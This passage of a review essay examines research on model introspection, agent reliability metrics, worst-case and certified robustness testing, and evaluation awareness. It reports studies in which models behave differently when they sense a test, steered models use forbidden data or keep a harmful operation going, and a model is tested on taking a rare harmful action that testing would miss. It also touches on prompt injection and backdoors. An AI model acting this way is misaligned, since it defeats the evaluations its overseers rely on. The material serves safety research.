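Singh and colleagues separated them with "gaslight trials", in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but the researchers did not change its activations. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. When the researchers added manipulation through the text as a third option,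 the models still could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. Llama mostly chose an injected thought, and Gemma mostly chose no intervention.

This is good evidence that a "yes" from these models doesn't specifically indicate that someone changed their activations, but weaker evidence that they can't detect such changes. A model could recognise a gaslight trial by reading the prompt, which is openly written to make it obsessed with something. Their failure on this easy part of the task suggests that the models had trouble with the three-way question itself, and their answers also varied with its wording.

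Lindsey had tested a related distinction by injecting a vector for "bread" over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. Claude could usually repeat the sentence when asked for the text, and name "bread" when asked what word it was thinking about, so the vector had not simply replaced the text. But Claude could do both without detecting that one came from tampering, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

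#### The same answer from different causes

The explanations so far make identical predictions for the basic experiment and different ones for the controls:

| Cause of a "yes" | Normal trial | Injection | Gaslight prompt | Unrelated question during an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the activations | no | yes | no | no |
| Anything unusual | no | yes | yes | no |
| A general push towards "yes" | no | yes | no | shifts towards yes |

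A model can therefore score perfectly on normal and injection trials for any of these reasons. In other perturbation experiments too, a correct response shows that the model is sensitive to the perturbation, but the cause may be simpler than the ability the researcher meant to test.

Even if a model matched the first row, Singh and colleagues would also want evidence about its internal organisation, because behaviour alone may never distinguish real self-monitoring from a threshold rule. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If normal activations have a length of about 5, injections raise it to 15 and the threshold is 10, the rule is always right. It has privileged access, since the text doesn't reveal the length, but it doesn't represent its own state as altered.

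Part of the disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. Lindsey lists a similar requirement among the criteria for introspection and says that the experiments don't demonstrate it directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions. A threshold rule might be good enough for warning someone that an attacker is steering a model. It would be useless for finding out why the model rejected a loan application, because the rejection may not have involved anything unusual.

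### A circuit behind the detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the internal evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. They found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts, then traced how an injection changes the answer. The injection soon activates features that they call evidence carriers. These suppress late-layer features, called gates, that normally promote the answer "No".

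The base model doesn't have this circuit, which seems to develop during the later stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The base version of OLMo 3 could locate an altered sentence without such training, which also suggests that localisation and detection differ. Training may also hide the ability to detect changes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that removing the directions associated with refusal from Gemma-3-27B in this study raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that has learned to deny having inner states may answer "no" regardless of what its activations contain.

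Macar, Yang and colleagues argue that a general push towards "yes" can't easily explain these findings, and a pathway with several stages supports their argument. But they describe what they found as "genuine anomaly detection", which is close to the simpler explanation that Singh and colleagues propose. Testing whether the evidence carriers respond to gaslight prompts would help to decide between the two explanations. If the carriers respond equally to these prompts and to changes in the model's activations, the circuit detects unusual states in general.

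### What outsiders can't test

Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also tested explanations that don't involve introspection and examined how often models deny having mental states because of how they have learned to describe themselves. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

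The conflicting results for single models fit this description. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with one. The forum post on Llama 3.1 405B reports a search across many layers and strengths that found no successes by Lindsey's strict criterion.

None of this settles what happens in Claude. Shiller considers the most capable models the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't access those models' activations. Outsiders can show that a simpler cause produces similar answers in an open model, but they can't check whether the same cause produced Claude's 20%. Shiller argues that researchers with access should now have to show that their models are different. This is reasonable because the open models' results look much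 like Claude's and the necessary controls already exist.

Anthropic could, for instance, give Claude gaslight prompts and measure its logits on questions it is unsure about. If Claude reported injections but not gaslight prompts, and its other answers didn't shift, neither a general sensitivity to unusual states nor a push towards "yes" would explain the 20%. A threshold on activation length still might, so the researchers would also have to vary length independently of the concept and trace which components produce the report.

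## Judging whether an AI agent will behave reliably

A company that wants Claude to answer its customers needs to know whether Claude will handle next month's requests as well as it handled those in the trial. Increasingly, the model a company uses is an agent, which works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a web browser or a booking database. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that definitions vary. The company can't look at the model's activations, and the usual evidence is a single success rate on a benchmark.

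In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate leaves out too much. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can send those tasks to a person, but if it fails on a different tenth each time, the owner can't tell which ones to send. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics, and concluded that accuracy had improved rapidly over two years while reliability had improved only slightly.

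### Rewordings, broken tools and new formats

One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that people find easy but that take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. In the other, τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent passes a task only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

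They ran every task five times unchanged, then changed one thing at a time:

- Prompts: GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Tools: software between the agent and its tools simulated faults, such as timeouts and server errors, in 20% of calls.
- Environment: the same information arrived in another format. The flight database might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

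Each kind of change has its own robustness score:

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it (capped at 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The formula compares totals, so an agent still scores 1 if a rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail.

Outcome consistency uses the five unchanged runs. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

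outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The first version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the correction. With so few runs, the new formula still gives scores that are slightly too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2.

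Three other consistency metrics compare the types of action an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends. Predictability depends on the agent's own estimate, after each task, of how likely it is to have succeeded. Calibration asks whether tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination asks whether successes get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score combines the two:

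Brier score = 1 − average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes the last two metrics, how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm this does, because a rare disaster would barely change the average.

### What improved along with accuracy

These are four of the 15 agents on the dashboard, identified by their place in the overall ranking:

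| Place | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Robustness to faults | Robustness to new formats | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 3rd | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 7th | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 15th | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

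The weakest agent is nearly as consistent as the best, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. The most accurate agent hardly distinguishes its successes from its failures, with a discrimination score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Across the 15 agents, overall scores follow accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. But the overall score partly rewards accuracy itself, because it includes the Brier score, which can rise even if an agent gets no better at judging its own success. For example, an agent that always reports 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%. The Brier score accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap in overall score between the first and last agents.

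The rewording results support the main conclusion more clearly. The five most accurate agents succeed more than twice as often as the five least accurate, but their average robustness to rewording is only slightly higher (0.89 versus 0.85). However, some rewordings are easier than the originals. One GAIA-style question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings is directly about Paris. Rabanser and colleagues describe no check that the rewordings kept the original meaning, apart from a filter for very short texts.

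The scores for faults are probably high partly because agents rarely see a fault. In the published pseudocode, the fault software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would then see a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and would have a 19% chance of seeing any fault in a task with ten calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that scores for faults and formats are close to the ceiling, and that their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

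The final version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton also closed several leaks that had let some agents read the correct answers in a file or look them up online.

### Harder changes and newer models

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models released since then and used more damaging changes. They altered the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier work or the description of a tool. They changed each of these in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or adding something false, which makes 12 kinds of change. If information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it. The tasks came from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which covers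 work across several software applications.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unchanged | APEX-Agents, changed | Toolathlon, unchanged | Toolathlon, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

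The average robustness scores, calculated with the formula of Rabanser and colleagues, are 0.78 and 0.74. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the unchanged APEX-Agents tasks and lost almost half of it, while the similarly capable V4-Pro lost 4%. The ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so a robustness score from one kind of work is a poor guide to robustness in another. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because each benchmark had only 25 tasks.

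Hidden errors did more damage than obvious ones. In Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran, so the agent got no error message to show that it had misunderstood. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after passing the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. They describe these as all such runs, but the 30 are probably a selection. Only ten are from APEX-Agents, where success fell from 88% to 47% over 300 runs, which implies more than 100 such failures if each run either passes or fails.

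### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets through 300 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.00994)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. When no trial fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The agent may be much more reliable than this, but the record is compatible with about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

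Whether 1% is acceptable depends on whether anyone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, but nobody reviews a refund before an agent pays it.

The trials also have to be independent, which repeated runs of one task are not. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Claude completed 70.2% of its tasks in a single run and 61.2% in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard, three successes in a row would have happened only 0.702³ = 35% of the time. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, as they did with the rewritten mathematics problems, so repeating a task adds little evidence. Xu and colleagues gave each model 300 changed runs per benchmark, 12 for each of 25 tasks. If success depended only on the task, a perfect record would amount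 to 25 successful trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 11%.

When the computer-use agents' environments differed only cosmetically between runs, the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs fell to 55.7%.

The bound covers only the kinds of task and change that the tester sampled, in the proportions sampled. Suppose 2% of real requests involve something that never came up in testing, such as a customer who writes in two languages, and the agent fails on half of those requests. That adds 10,000 failures per million requests, even if the agent passed every test.

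In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic notes that a model could exploit this gap between testing and use by taking a harmful action so rarely that testing would miss it, but often enough that it would very likely happen after release. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.5 could do this when asked. The testers told the model how many times they would call it and that 10% of the calls were tests. It had to print "BACKDOOR" in at least one of the other calls and in none of the tests, without being told which calls were tests.

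Opus 4.5 failed except when the number of calls was trivially small. When it could reason in private, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 calls. This is close to the best that a model deciding each call independently at random could do, which is about 70%, reached at a rate of one call in 390. Anthropic calls the test a toy, and the released model cannot reason in private.

### Searching for failures and ruling them out

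These tests measure average-case reliability: the tester samples changes and counts failures. An average is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues exclude from their study, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works. If one phrasing in 10,000 makes an agent leak a customer's data, a test of 300 random phrasings will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who tries 50,000 will almost certainly find it.

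In worst-case testing, researchers search for inputs that make the model fail, as an attacker would. In one kind of test, a program repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a forbidden output. In another, the researcher hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, as the benchmark AgentDojo does. A successful search proves that the failure exists, which an average score cannot do, but an unsuccessful one shows only that the search found nothing within its budget.

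Certified robustness goes further and proves that no change within a defined set can alter the output. For large networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. For images, the alteration is random noise added to the pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner of the vote stays the same for every image within a certain distance:

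distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the size of the noise, *p* is the winner's share of the vote (above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the distance is 1.16.

A version for text hides words instead. Suppose a classifier sees a random ten words of a 100-word message, and 80% of such samples give the verdict "harmless". An attacker replaces three words. The chance that a sample avoids all three is:

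(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

At most 27% of the votes can change, so "harmless" keeps more than half of them and still wins. This holds whichever three words the attacker picks and whatever replaces them. If the attacker replaces four words, 35% of the votes could change, and the guarantee lapses. (In practice, researchers estimate the vote from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level.)

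The proof covers only replacements of up to three words in this message. It doesn't cover an added paragraph or a false tool description, and it doesn't show that the label "harmless" was correct. The method is also poorly suited to agents, because an agent takes a long series of actions instead of producing one label, and each action changes what it reads next.

| Approach | What a pass shows | What could still go wrong |
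|---|---|---|
| Average-case test | Failures are probably rarer than some rate on inputs like those sampled | Rare failures, attacks, new kinds of input |
| Worst-case search | This search found no failure | A better search, or a different kind of attack |
| Certificate | No change in the defined set alters this output | Any change outside the set, or an output that was wrong from the start |

### When the model recognises the test

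We learn little from even a large and varied sample if the agent behaves differently when someone is testing it. One of the leaks Princeton closed in the GAIA runs was a file path containing the benchmark's name. Recent models can often detect a test without such a clue.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the effect by steering. The researchers identified directions in the activations that seemed to represent being in a test, suppressed them, and repeated the safety tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the directions came from sparse autoencoder features and from pairs of prompts, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one.

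One test gave Sonnet 4.5 real user data labelled "Do Not Use" and a strong incentive to train on it. The unsteered model left the data out. With a feature for "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model used the data while writing that this broke the rules. In another test, a mine was poisoning the water of nearby villages. The unsteered model wrote that the scenario looked like a test and refused to take part, but the steered model kept production going. Steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8% on tests where the unsteered model had shown none.

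In steering conditions where Sonnet 4.5 talked less about being tested, it generally behaved in more concerning ways, though the trend was noisy. Anthropic suggests that an internal representation of being tested may cause both the talk and the good behaviour, or that the talk itself may restrain the model. Neither explanation requires strategic deception, Anthropic adds, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles. Anthropic also reports that no steering condition made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

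To see whether the same features matter without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 responses that an earlier snapshot of the model gave to 100 tempting scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance but only weakly, so they explain at most a small part of the variation.

A third reading, which deserves more attention, is that suppressing a feature for suspicious content could make the model easier to deceive without changing whether it represents its situation as a test. Such a feature probably also helps the model detect dishonest users. Results from Claude Mythos Preview fit this reading. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's 2026 system card, reports that suppressing such directions made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking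 and self-preservation. The summary also reports that, across six steering conditions, misaligned behaviour tended to increase with awareness of being tested, the reverse of the trend in Sonnet 4.5.

A good control would be to steer the model in real conversations that it already takes to be real. If steering only removes the model's belief that it is being tested, it should change little in these conversations. If the model becomes more compliant anyway, the steering has some other effect. Steering in random directions at the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from pushing the model into an off-distribution state.

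Later cards report small but persistent effects. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in previous models, though Anthropic still considered the increase modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use can largely be told apart from its internal representations. It again found only modest effects on behaviour.

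How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an early version of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 36.3% of runs, and Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But when the testers asked directly whether a transcript came from a test, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5.

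### Checking the suspicion by other methods

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for awareness that the model doesn't express. Their method trains two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have captured much of the information. During a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, one of these texts read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning contained no such suspicion.

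The researchers described in text the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 texts referred to one. These texts contain invented details, so a single one is weak evidence. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the model's belief should have changed.

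- Tests against real use: more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 real coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering: in six evaluations, adding a direction for being tested raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
- Realism: Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

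The steering result is the weakest of the three as evidence of belief. The researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations and then read those activations, so they would have found the vector whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The result does confirm that the steering changes what it is supposed to change. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because the researchers altered only the text.

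The absolute numbers are less informative. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the measure flagged 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% of real traffic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20%, for example, doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule of flagging a transcript if any one of 50 texts suggests a test is arbitrary, and a false alarm on one text in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss obvious cases, and on the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than were flagged from the model's own words.

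This work supports the claim that Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested more often than it says so. It doesn't measure how much that representation changes the model's behavior, so the evidence for such an effect still comes from the steering experiments. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommends building more realistic tests, because even perfect knowledge of how a model acts in contrived ones would not be enough.

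### Warning signals while the agent runs

An operator who can't rule out failures in advance may still be able to catch them as they happen. Asking the agent how confident it is is easy, but the discrimination scores show that its answer may help very little. *Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) proposes disturbing the model slightly and observing how it reacts. The method is named after microsaccades, the tiny movements the eye makes while fixed on something.

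1. The model reads a text normally. The researchers save each head's attention pattern and the probabilities for the next token.
2. The model reads the text again, with an extra signal added to each token's vector. The signal is a set of sine and cosine waves that depend on the token's position.
3. The researchers measure how much each attention pattern and the next-token probabilities have changed.
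4. A small classifier takes these differences and labels the case as normal or as misbehaviour.

They tested this on three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using datasets of false statements, toxic text, jailbreaks and backdoors (harmful behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger). They report that it detects all four kinds of failure and conclude that models "already encode the internal evidence needed to flag their own failures".

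That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The language model needs no retraining, but the classifier in step 4 is trained on examples that people have labelled as normal or misbehaving. Like any probe, it may rely on any difference between the two sets. Many jailbreaks, for instance, are long prompts with strange endings, and a longer text has a larger attention pattern in which changes can add up. The obvious null comparisons are a classifier given only the length of the prompt and one given the attention patterns without the disturbance. If either does as well, the disturbance adds no useful information.

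The signal also differs in kind, not just in size, from what the models normally receive. The study used Llama and Qwen, which mark positions by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, so they never receive added waves in normal use. Their reactions may still be informative, but the input is off-distribution.

This would matter little to an operator if the detector worked on new cases. Researchers should check that by training it on some kinds of attack and testing it on others, because the next attack will probably differ from those in the training set. The rate of false alarms matters just as much. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful outputs but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In a million outputs, it would flag 950 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

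Even a detector that passed these tests would not establish why the model fails. Melo and colleagues suggest that a lie may require the model to ignore relevant context, and that disturbing the positions exposes this. But the disturbance is applied after the misbehaviour, and the model's reaction is only correlated with that misbehaviour. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to replace the attention patterns of the heads that react most with those from a truthful answer to the same question, then check whether the model still lies.
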